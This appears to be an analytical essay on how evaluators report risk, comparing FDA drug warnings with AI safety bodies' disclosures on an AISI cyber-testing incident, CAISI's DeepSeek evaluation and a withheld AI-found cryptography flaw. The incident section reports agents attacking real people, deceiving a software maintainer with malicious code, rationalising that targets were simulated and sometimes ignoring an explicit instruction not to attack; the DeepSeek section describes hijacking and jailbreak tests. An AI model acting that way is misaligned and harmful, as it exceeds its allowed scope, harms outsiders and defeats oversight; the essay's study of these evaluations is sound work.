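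The boxed warning had lasted more than seven years, and its effect on use is hard to isolate. Pfizer's worldwide sales of the drug fell from $883 million in 2007 to $700 million in 2009, then passed $1 billion in 2018, after the FDA removed the warning. The timing is consistent with the warning having reduced use, but prices also changed, and the sales include countries outside the FDA's jurisdiction. In 2008, the US aviation regulator also banned pilots from taking varenicline, which generated bad publicity of its own.

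Based on the trial's results, for every 1,000 smokers who chose a patch instead of varenicline because of the warning, about 60 fewer would have stayed off cigarettes through week 24. Smoking kills around half of long-term smokers, so a false alarm about a drug that helps people quit can also lead to deaths.

### Did warnings about antidepressants do harm?

In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning that antidepressants increase the risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents. In 2007 it extended the warning to adults up to age 24. The evidence was better than for varenicline because it came from randomised trials. FDA staff had pooled 24 trials with more than 4,400 young patients. About 4% of those on an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on a placebo, and no patients killed themselves.

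Some researchers believe that the warning caused more suicidal behaviour than it prevented, by frightening families and doctors away from treatment. Gibbons and colleagues (2007) found that prescriptions for young Americans fell by about 22% after the first official warnings, and that the youth suicide rate rose by 14% between 2003 and 2004. In a study of 11 American health plans, Lu and colleagues (2014) found that antidepressant use among adolescents fell by 31% compared with the earlier trend, while poisonings with psychiatric drugs, used as a sign of suicide attempts, rose by 22%.

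Both studies have serious problems. Most of the fall in prescriptions came after 2004, too late to explain a rise in suicides that year. Lu and colleagues found no change in deaths by suicide. Catherine Barber and colleagues objected that poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts because they include accidents and recreational use. They also objected that other national data showed no increase in self-harm. In 2003, British regulators advised against most of these drugs for under-18s. Wheeler and colleagues (2008) found that prescribing in Britain fell by about half without any clear change in suicide or in hospital admissions for self-harm.

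The dispute continues. Soumerai and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research in *Health Affairs* and concluded that the warnings had reduced care and increased suicides. Soumerai also worked on the 2014 study, and most of the evidence in the review compares trends before and after the warnings, which can't fully separate their effect from other changes in those years. The fall in treatment is well established, but a rise in suicidal behaviour, though plausible, is much less certain.

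The FDA wanted doctors to watch young patients closely in the first weeks of treatment, and had not asked them to stop prescribing. Morrato and colleagues (2008) found that doctors did not see these patients more often after the warning. So the public responded strongly to the hazard but hardly at all to the advice. Evaluators who warn about an AI model risk the same response if they describe a frightening ability in the headline and leave the precautions to the last paragraph.

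### The institute's incident of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. The institute had been testing how well AI agents could break into a simulated network. It had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Some agents had used that access to target real people and organisations. The institute stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour.

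It published three main accounts over the next three months.

| Date | What AISI reported | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August | How many runs and actions, possible causes, planned security changes | How likely the behaviour is elsewhere, whether the agents knew their targets were real |
| 1 October | Three security changes made, most testing able to resume | Further security work, why the agents acted as they did |
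| 23 October | Experiments on the behaviour and reasoning of the main model involved | The role of its training, behaviour in ordinary use, an outside review by METR |

The first account, AISI's *Incident Report*, gave both the number of runs affected and the total number of runs. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused it. AISI had already told GitHub, where this happened, and worked with it to notify the users involved.

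Across seven models, 10 of 122 runs (8%) involved unauthorised actions. The rate was 21% for Mythos 5 (9 of 43 runs) and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (1 of 35). The 95% interval for Mythos 5, calculated as if the runs were independent, is 11% to 35%. This is probably too narrow, because some later agents found and reused material that an earlier one had left online. It also applies only to a test with open internet access, no filters and, in some runs, instructions that wrongly made the task look impossible.

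The institute asked readers to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance". It could not say how likely such behaviour was in other settings, and it was not certain when the agents had understood that their actions were real. It described its analysis of the second point as mixed and "ongoing".

Other passages were less careful. AISI referred to "potentially deceptive" behaviour in its caveats, but wrote without qualification that "deception emerged" when explaining the causes. It also called the test a "controlled evaluation", which is an odd description because agents had contacted strangers on the internet. The headline of Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* included neither the caution nor the unusual test conditions. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) took the disclosure as an admission of fault and wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other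 companies".

That reading is harsh, but AISI had invited it by admitting its mistakes. It wrote that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved and had no monitoring designed to watch the test live. According to Out-Law, some commentators had suspected that the summer's AI security incidents were stunts to show off the developers' tools. An evaluator that explains how its precautions failed gives people less reason to suspect a stunt.

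### What the October reports added

On 1 October, AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests. The August post had listed the same three changes as lessons, without a date or condition. In October, AISI described them as commitments it had made before resuming its riskiest tests. It called the work a first phase and said most testing could now restart.

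Reporting on each promise by name was good practice, but it showed only that AISI had made the changes, not that they would work. In the August post, AISI had also promised more checks that tasks were set up correctly, but the Zero Energy test in November still contained a setup error. That error only made a simulated network easier to attack.

The third account dealt with whether the model had known what it was doing. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the most serious run in a simulation without internet access. They gave the model up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16. Yet when it had about four or more pieces and the researchers asked it directly, it answered more often than not that the attack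 would do harm and was out of scope.

Mythos 5 also often stated that its target was simulated, but Järviniemi and colleagues judged its reasons invalid. They concluded that the evidence supports a hypothesis of "motivated reasoning", in which the model reasons its way to concluding that its plan is acceptable. This partly answers the question from August, but what a model writes is imperfect evidence of what it would treat as true. They found a similar gap between answers and actions in five of the six other models compared.

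AISI had suggested in August that one cause of the incident was that nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The report presents this as a worrying failure, and it is one, since the 95% interval runs from 4% to 30%. But the instruction worked in the other 22 samples, whereas the extra facts about the maintainer had stopped no attacks. A clear rule in the original test might have prevented much of the incident, though not reliably enough to replace a technical barrier.

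Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), a parallel analysis published the same day, gives the same count of 9 runs in 43. The two organisations had shared transcripts and discussed their findings, so their agreement on the facts is not independent confirmation. They disagreed about why newer models behaved better in the simulations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the competing explanations as better training and awareness of being evaluated. Järviniemi and colleagues suspected that awareness explained part of the improvement. If they are right, a newer model's good record in tests is weaker evidence of how it would behave in ordinary use.

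### How the accounts changed

The counts stayed the same from August to October, but AISI's wording about harm became more definite. In August AISI wrote that its investigations "have not evidenced any resulting real-world harm", and its technical report used the phrase "to the best of our knowledge". By 23 October AISI (2026) was writing that "no real-world harm was caused". AISI may have learned enough in between to justify the change, but the sentence doesn't mention any new check, so readers can't tell whether it reports a new finding or loosely summarises the earlier one.

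Anthropic corrected its own record more clearly, showing readers what had changed and how hard it had looked for more incidents. On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, it disclosed three incidents in which its models gained access to outside systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) raised the number to four on 9 September. Anthropic explained in the opening paragraph that its first search had missed a set of transcripts, which it found while preparing material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

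AISI had begun a similar search. By August it had scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### Status, next steps and closure

The FDA's quarterly list always gives an entry's status in the same column. AISI's caveats were more informative, but readers had to find them in a long post. The FDA's longer notices have become less clear about whether a finding is preliminary. The 2007 notice on varenicline had "early communication" in its title, but in 2010 the agency began to publish both early and settled findings as "Drug Safety Communications". AISI could easily have used a title such as "Preliminary incident report, analysis continuing", which headlines could have repeated.

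AISI followed through on promised next steps much faster than the FDA. It reported on its three security changes within nine weeks and on the model's reasoning within 12, while the FDA needed seven years from the boxed warning to resolve the question about varenicline. AISI had an advantage, because it could rerun a model in a simulation, while the FDA had to wait for a trial of more than 8,000 people. AISI's main unfinished promise was the independent review. In August it was still agreeing the scope with METR, and on 23 October it was still giving METR the transcripts and access needed for the review. It had set no public date for either step.

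The FDA closed the varenicline question with a dated notice that identified the earlier notice it updated, the new evidence and the remaining risk. AISI has part of such a system, since it gave the incident a number, INC-2026-07-28-01, and used it in the August and October technical reports. But its blog listed no closing notice up to 26 October. Readers who find the August post through a search engine need a link at the top to the later findings, and eventually to a final notice with METR's conclusions, the results of the search through past tests and the evidence for saying that nobody was harmed.

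## The US government's evaluation of DeepSeek

The UK institute described its July incident in its own words, but a cabinet member helped announce the US centre's first evaluation of Chinese AI models. The centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the evaluation on 30 September 2025. It reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek performed worse than leading American ones and were easier to misuse. In the press release announcing these findings, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, concluded that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

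### What CAISI compared

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), some public and some private, according to NIST's press release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Thirteen measured performance in subjects such as hacking, programming, science and mathematics.

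Other tests measured security and political content. In an agent hijacking test, a model works as an assistant with access to material such as emails, and the testers hide an attacker's instructions in that material. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. In a jailbreaking test, the testers reword a malicious request to get past the model's refusals. To measure political content, CAISI asked sensitive questions and counted how often the answers repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

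| Finding | DeepSeek | American comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Followed an attacker's hidden instructions | 12 times as likely (R1-0528) | "Frontier" models, no rates given |
| Answered overtly malicious requests after a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% for "reference" models |
| Repeated misleading party narratives | Four times as many | "Reference" models, no counts given |
| Cost for similar performance | V3.1 | One model 35% cheaper on average |

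The cheaper model was GPT-5-mini, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reversed the comparison and reported that DeepSeek cost 35% more. But if GPT-5-mini costs 35% less, or 65 cents for each dollar spent on DeepSeek, then DeepSeek costs 1/0.65 ≈ 1.54 times as much, or about 54% more.

CAISI also compared DeepSeek with different American models for different findings. It used the best American model for performance and a small, cheap one for cost. Each choice is reasonable for its own question, but CAISI did not show that any single American model had both the top scores and the lower price. Scores that CAISI published in December 2025 show how much the choice of model matters.

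| Benchmark | Best American score | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5% (GPT-5) | 49.5% | 40.0% |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 66.7% (Opus 4) | 42.2% | 36.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 66.7% (Opus 4) | 42.6% | 54.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 90.2% (Opus 4) | 85.5% | 89.0% |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9% (GPT-5) | 71.2% | 79.3% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9% (GPT-5) | 72.9% | 77.6% |

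The American lead in hacking was large. GPT-5 solved the equivalent of about 29 of the 40 Cybench tasks, and DeepSeek's V3.1 solved 16. The two countries' models were almost level on general knowledge. V3.1 beat gpt-oss, the only American model compared that has public weights, on four of these six benchmarks, and it beat Opus 4 on the science and mathematics ones. It is fair to conclude from these scores that the best American model usually beats DeepSeek, but not that American AI dominates.

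### What "12 times" leaves out

The press release gives the hijacking result only as a ratio, and both Axios and MeriTalk repeated it that way. R1-0528 can't have obeyed the attacker more than 100% of the time, so if the ratio compares average rates, the American average was at most 100/12, or about 8%, and could have been far lower.

Suppose a company's AI assistant receives ten hijacking attempts a year. If the two rates were 12% and 1%, the company should expect about one successful attack a year with DeepSeek and one every ten years with an American model, so switching models would nearly solve the problem. If the rates were 96% and 8%, it should expect almost ten a year with DeepSeek and 0.8 with an American model. The company would then need other protection whichever model it chose, such as requiring a person to approve outgoing emails.

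CAISI could easily have avoided this, as its jailbreaking result shows. The ratio there is also about 12, but CAISI gave both rates (94% and 8%), so readers can see that the American models failed about one time in twelve.

A hijacking rate also depends on the attacks used. CAISI has explained elsewhere that a model can resist known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. Attacks it developed specifically for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded much more often than the old ones had. The figure of 12 therefore applies to one set of attacks. In a later post, CAISI described the DeepSeek models as "more vulnerable" than leading American ones, which is less striking but more likely to remain true when the attacks change.

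### Three versions of the result

| Text | The comparison | The risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical report | Preliminary, using measurements "known to have methodological limitations" | Growing use "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security |
| Press release | DeepSeek models "lag behind" in performance, cost, security and adoption | Shortcomings in security and censorship "may pose a risk" to the same three |
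| Lutnick's statement | "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" | Relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted" |

CAISI left the technical report's limits out of its press release, though MeriTalk quoted them. Readers of the release would have gained little from one of them, CAISI's statement that including a model did not assert its "superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general". Agencies often use such language to avoid endorsing products, but CAISI had just found some models superior on specific tasks. A warning that the hijacking ratio could change with different attacks would have been more useful.

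Before Lutnick mentioned national risk, the technical report already contained the sentence about national security, which is quoted in Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI had measured a hazard, but to assess the risk it also needed to know how many organisations use DeepSeek's models and what they let the models do. Its main evidence on this was that downloads had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. A downloaded model might never be used, and the figure doesn't show how many of the models in use can read a company's email, so it was honest to write "may".

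The press release listed performance and cost alongside security. A model that is worse at mathematics or more expensive is a worse purchase, but that doesn't make it a threat to national security. Lutnick treated the whole list as one weakness that "isn't just technical". He also dropped "may" and extended the conclusion from DeepSeek to all foreign AI, though CAISI had tested only one foreign company's models. Even Chinese AI includes more than DeepSeek, since the research institute Stanford HAI points out that developers around the world widely use Alibaba's Qwen models, which have a separate history.

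The last step was to use the risk as a reason for legislation. Congressman Darin LaHood told Axios that he hoped the report would build support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies called the Chinese models "like Huawei on steroids", referring to the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. A ban on government devices may well be sensible because DeepSeek's own app sends users' data to servers in China, but that argument doesn't depend on any of the results above.

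### Was the evaluation fair?

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". He has an interest in the matter because he makes AI models without safety restrictions. Some of his essay also attacks claims about spyware that he attributes to the online panic after the report. But several of his objections to the evaluation are serious.

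Nobody outside CAISI can reproduce results from its private benchmarks. CAISI has a good reason to keep some tests private, since a developer can train a model on public questions and raise its score without making it more capable. But by 2026 its hijacking test was private, so outsiders could check CAISI's mathematics scores much more easily than its security results, which matter most to a claim about danger.

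Hartford also complains, wrongly, that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models. The comparison included gpt-oss, which he himself mentions as easy to jailbreak. He is right that it left out Llama, from the American company Meta, and the open models of the French company Mistral. Without them, it is hard to tell whether DeepSeek's weak security comes from being Chinese, from having public weights or from a small budget for safety training. A government that warns against foreign AI needs to know the cause, even though a company choosing between these particular models doesn't.

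His point about political bias is similar. CAISI looked for Chinese government narratives but not American ones. The test can show that DeepSeek repeats the Chinese party line more often than American models do, which is useful to know, but not that American models are neutral.

Finally, Hartford argues that the government had a policy goal before the testing began. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI's duties include assessing "adversary" systems. This determined what CAISI studied and probably how the department announced it. It doesn't show that CAISI biased its measurements, and some evidence suggests it didn't. CAISI later checked its Cybench transcripts and disclosed three instances in which GPT-5 had found a solution online instead of working it out. It found none for DeepSeek's R1 or R1-0528. Even if GPT-5 had lost credit for a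 whole task in each instance, its score would have fallen by 7.5 points, less than its 33.5-point lead over V3.1.

The best defence of the evaluation is that it answered a practical question. A company that wants an AI agent to handle its email needs to know how easily a stranger can take control of the agent, and the model's developer has little reason to publish that. The gap between 94% and 8% is also too large to dismiss as an artefact of the method. CAISI's case would have been more convincing without Lutnick's statement, which gave critics a reason to ignore the measurements.

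### The later evaluations

CAISI's next evaluation of a Chinese model, published on 12 December 2025, covered Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. It was titled simply "CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking", and no politician appeared on the page. This time CAISI also gave an absolute figure for political content. The model's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points, roughly the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528, but its answers in English agreed with only 7%. CAISI warned that these scores were "not directly comparable" with those in the September report because it had expanded the set of questions. Without that warning, readers could easily have attributed differences caused by the new questions to the models.

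CAISI (2026) reported in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. The model was only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen. CAISI said it had chosen its own benchmarks before seeing the results, which answers one suspicion about an evaluator with a political mandate, that it picked benchmarks to get the result it wanted. CAISI also found that V4 was cheaper than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks, the reverse of its 2025 finding on cost.

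To estimate the lag, CAISI used a method from school examinations called item response theory. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and sets the probability of success at

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI then converted ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a 95% interval of 28 points either way. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task where V4 has an even chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time. CAISI gave intervals for the scores but none for its estimate of an eight-month American lead, the number people were most likely to repeat. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* presented the estimate as evidence of a widening gap, although CAISI had written that the lead "tends to" be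 roughly eight months.

The clearest change in tone came in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026). CAISI called GLM-5.2 "probably" the most capable model with public weights when it was released, and its security "mixed". None of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks ever succeeded against the model. But it answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did, and it never refused to help on ten tasks that involved developing software attacks. The hijacking result is a good reason not to generalise from DeepSeek to other Chinese models, or to foreign models as a whole.

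Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI used the word "preliminary" in the title of their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They explained that Kimi K3's overall score had a wide interval because it came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. The model achieved the most serious kind of attack on none of these tasks, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20. Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones, the UK institute's weakly defended network, in one of ten attempts, and the institutes listed how that network differs from a real one. By early December, NIST had also posted an item on GLM-5.3. It opens with the model's release dates, and neither its title nor its first lines include a politician's verdict.

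The presentation improved, but CAISI still handles changes badly. It put an "updated" date on its DeepSeek, Kimi K2, V4 and Kimi K3 pages without explaining what it changed. GLM-5.2's score on the software attack benchmark was 21.4% in the report on that model and 24% on the Kimi K3 page, and CAISI doesn't explain the difference. Different settings could account for the gap, but a reader can't tell whether it is a revision or a correction.

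Careful wording also didn't stop people from choosing the half of a result they preferred. The Decoder's headline focused on how far Kimi K3 trailed American models, while TechInformed's focused on its completion of a simulated network attack. A November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) repeated the comparison with Huawei and found that the risks of Chinese models were increasing "as PRC models become more capable". In 2025, Lutnick had instead presented DeepSeek's weakness as the reason to avoid foreign AI. Both arguments can be right, since a poorly secured model endangers its users and a capable one can help attackers. But if weak and strong results lead to the same warning, an evaluator has to say which danger it measured.

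## The December 2026 cryptography warning: findings whose evidence is withheld

On 2 December 2026, US agencies warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use, but the agencies published no evidence and did not name the algorithms. The details could help someone read private messages or forge digital signatures. But without them, the people who run banks, hospitals and websites had to decide how fast to act on a finding they couldn't check. By contrast, readers who distrusted the US government's verdict on DeepSeek could look up many of the scores behind it.

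### From rumour to joint statement

Rumours that AI had broken widely used encryption were already circulating in November. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported that researchers had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) to assess such advances. On 30 November, Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematics behind the "post-quantum" standards that NIST adopted to withstand future quantum computers.

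Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The agency's reason, as quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), was that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that, alongside existing concerns about quantum computing, presented "a significant threat". On the same day the NSA and two other US agencies judged in a joint statement that recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

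Britain's NCSC confirmed the discovery on 3 December (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI revealed in a joint statement that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026).

| Source | Asserted | Withheld | Told people to do |
|---|---|---|---|
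| US agencies, 2 December | Discoveries affect some cryptography in use | The algorithms and the companies' names | Speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography |
| NCSC, 3 December | The discovery is new and valid, and the threat is not immediate | The algorithms, and whether an attack needs a quantum computer | Move the highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, as already planned |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | The flaws are mathematical, have always existed and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards | The algorithms, the methods and the exact dates of discovery | Follow the NSA's steps |

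The companies also confirmed that the weaknesses had nothing to do with Anthropic's lattice research. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, had noted on 2 December that it was unclear whether the NSA meant that research. NIST (2026) made this less clear the next day by writing that it had assessed the results "reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, thinks NIST meant the lattice work. If so, its reassurance didn't cover the secret findings.

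The word "separately" in the companies' statement is still ambiguous. If both companies found the same weakness, each has in effect confirmed the other's result, and a foreign laboratory could probably find it too. If they found different weaknesses, more systems may be vulnerable.

### A significant threat that isn't immediate

According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the NSA's "significant threat" with the three agencies' milder wording. Both can be true, because a threat that isn't "immediate and widespread" could still be immediate for a few systems or become widespread in several years.

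The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. A rule by the mathematician Michele Mosca shows why this matters. Let x be the number of years a secret must last, y the years an organisation needs to change its encryption, and z the years until an attack becomes practical. Some secrets will leak if

x + y > z.

Suppose a foreign ministry's messages must stay secret for 25 years, the ministry needs four years to change its systems, and an attack is ten years away. The ministry needs 29 years and has ten, so it is already late. A spy who copies a message today could read it in ten years, when it should have stayed secret for another 15. A signature that authorises a card payment matters for only a short time, so a bank has almost the full ten years to change its systems and can finish in time. This could explain why the NSA pressed operators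 of military networks to hurry while the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the public not to worry about their bank accounts.

People who haven't seen the withheld evidence can't do this calculation properly, because the companies published no estimate of z and Whitehouse gave none in Martin's account. Even a range of "three to fifteen years" would have helped a hospital decide how much to spend in 2027.

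When there is no estimate, people can look at what the best-informed organisations did. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems several years from now, but brought the move forward to the first half of 2027. That is better evidence of concern than an adjective, although AI companies are unusually attractive targets and might need to hurry when a hospital doesn't. Britain kept its 2030 deadline, and Whitehouse said only that organisations should stop treating it as optional.

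### Did an AI break RSA-2048?

RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography are the two main methods for securing connections to websites. *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography* (Tangermann, 2026) describes influencers who claimed to have heard that an AI had broken RSA-2048, which is RSA with a 2,048-bit key. After the NSA's notice, better-informed people offered clues that suggested different conclusions. Soghoian collected several of these clues, and bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) summarised a Financial Times report.

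| Who | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare | Assume the problem affects both RSA and elliptic curves | A private briefing |
| Financial Times | The research did not break RSA-2048 | Two unnamed people |
| Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptographic library | 256-bit elliptic curves are probably much weaker than people thought | Inference from the NSA's guidance |
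| Bruce Schneier, a security expert | Someone has "broken" P-256, a common elliptic curve | A source he considers reliable |

On this evidence, RSA-2048 is probably intact and elliptic curves are the more likely target. The NSA's guidance fits that reading because it suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet move. But none of the four published any proof, and some may have relied on the same sources. By 7 December neither the agencies nor the companies had named an algorithm.

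Schneier added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They can call an algorithm broken just because an attack is faster than its designers intended. Breaking P-256 should take about 2^128 operations. An attack that needed 2^100 would be about 270 million times faster, yet a machine doing a billion billion operations a second would still need around 40,000 years. An attack that took an afternoon would also count as a break, so a company that saw only "P-256 is broken" couldn't tell which it faced.

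Reassurances were just as easy to misread. Geller (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. This fairly described the public evidence, but the agencies had said that the important evidence wasn't public.

Bitcoin's price fell by about 20% in the week to 7 December, according to Tangermann. Bitcoin relies on elliptic curves for the signatures that authorise payments, so its holders had reason to worry. But Tangermann also reports that the price had fallen by more than 40% since early September, which implies that at least three-fifths of the fall came before that week. The joint statement calmed the market only briefly. The price rose by about 3%, from $43,300 to nearly $44,700, but lost the gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief.

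Soghoian worries more about rushed upgrades than about markets. An organisation that replaces its encryption without proper planning and testing can disable the systems it wants to protect. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, tried to prevent this by calling the change a strategic priority rather than an emergency, a distinction the agency should have made in its own notice.

### What would make the warning checkable

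Outsiders can place some trust in a finding whose evidence is withheld if a body they trust sees the evidence, states what it did and did not verify, and commits to a date or condition for fuller release. Anthropic's lattice research came close to this model. The company shared its results with several CIRG members two weeks before publishing them. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explained that the new attack would need a large quantum computer and far more than 2^1000 operations to break even the weakest versions of NIST's standards.

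CIRG also distinguished its own assessment from Anthropic's claims. It wrote that Anthropic "said" it had found no better attacks using ordinary computers, and did not present this as verified. Because Anthropic had published the mathematics, other cryptographers could also check CIRG's assessment.

The December warning met few of these conditions. Whitehouse called the discovery "valid", but that could mean that experts had confirmed a proof, run an attack on a weakened system or accepted an estimate. His confirmation may not be independent, because the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and he referred questions about the discoverers to the NSA. The companies also set no date or condition for publishing more.

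The NSA is an awkward choice of trusted body because, although it has the expertise, it also breaks codes to gather intelligence and can benefit when a weakness stays secret. Soghoian argues that the government should brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly, and that NIST rather than the NSA should represent it. CIRG could be that independent group, since most of its 21 members work at universities and they serve in a personal capacity. But each additional person who sees the evidence increases the chance of a leak.

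The US government may be moving in the opposite direction. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the NSA could require security clearances for this research and a first look at findings, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused work. A clearance system would reduce leaks, but it would also let the government restrict public comments by the only experts able to verify a warning.

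A company can sometimes prove that an attack works without explaining it. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green points out that outsiders can easily verify a complete attack like the one on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. They can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and check whether it recovers keys and signs messages they choose. If the code is too dangerous to share, they could send the company a test key and ask for a forged signature.

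But this would reveal which algorithm was vulnerable, and it works only for attacks that someone can finish. An attack that cuts the work from 2^128 operations to 2^100 is still too large to run, so the company could not demonstrate it. Green notes that computer-checked proofs can help with such results, but experts often still have to check whether the theorem states the right thing.

### METR's weak agreement with Anthropic

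METR faced a similar problem in October 2026, when it reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). METR had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause catastrophic harm, not because METR trusted their training or Anthropic's safeguards. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. In the climate scientists' terms, METR judged catastrophe unlikely but had little confidence in the evidence.

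METR's reason for agreeing matters as much as its agreement, because a verdict based on a model's limited ability can become outdated when a more capable model arrives.

METR also disclosed that the withheld examples made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers couldn't tell how much weaker, but they knew which way to adjust their own opinion. The NCSC could have done the same in December by saying whether the secret evidence was more or less worrying than the rumours about RSA-2048. That would have revealed something about the discovery, but much less than naming an algorithm would have.

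### Three tiers and a hard case

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies founded in 2023, has proposed three tiers of disclosure for tests of whether AI could help someone cause biological harm. Companies can publish information that is safe for anyone to have, share more sensitive information with trusted experts and officials, and keep the most dangerous details within a small group.

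This works well when the sensitive part is a detail, such as a test question about a particular virus, but less well when the conclusion itself is sensitive. Suppose a model already on sale gives beginners effective help with a difficult step in making a pathogen, and a simple trick defeats its safeguards. Publishing the step or the trick would help attackers, and even from the conclusion alone they would learn which model to use. A cautious company could therefore restrict the whole finding, although the public would bear the harm and might want the model withdrawn.

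An evaluator can reduce this conflict by releasing the conclusion and the method separately. Here, it could give the company a few days to block the trick or suspend the model. It could then announce that the model had crossed a danger threshold, that a named government body had confirmed this, and that a fuller account would follow after the repair or after 90 days, whichever came first. Security researchers often set a similar deadline when they report software flaws, because without one a company can delay indefinitely.

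The deadline needs an exception if the model's weights are public. Nobody can recall the copies, so a repair may never come. The evaluator would then have to decide which details to withhold permanently and say that it is doing so.

For cryptography, the useful middle step would be to name the algorithm and keep the attack secret. Suppose a company has 1,000 systems, of which 300 use elliptic curves, and can upgrade 100 a month. If it knows that elliptic curves are the problem, it can upgrade those 300 in three months. If it has to upgrade in random order, it will probably still have some vulnerable systems left in the tenth month. Attackers would also learn where to look, but Valsorda and Schneier had already pointed them towards elliptic curves by 4 December. Once so many people have guessed the algorithm, withholding its name protects less and still prevents defenders from planning.

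### When silence gives the answer away

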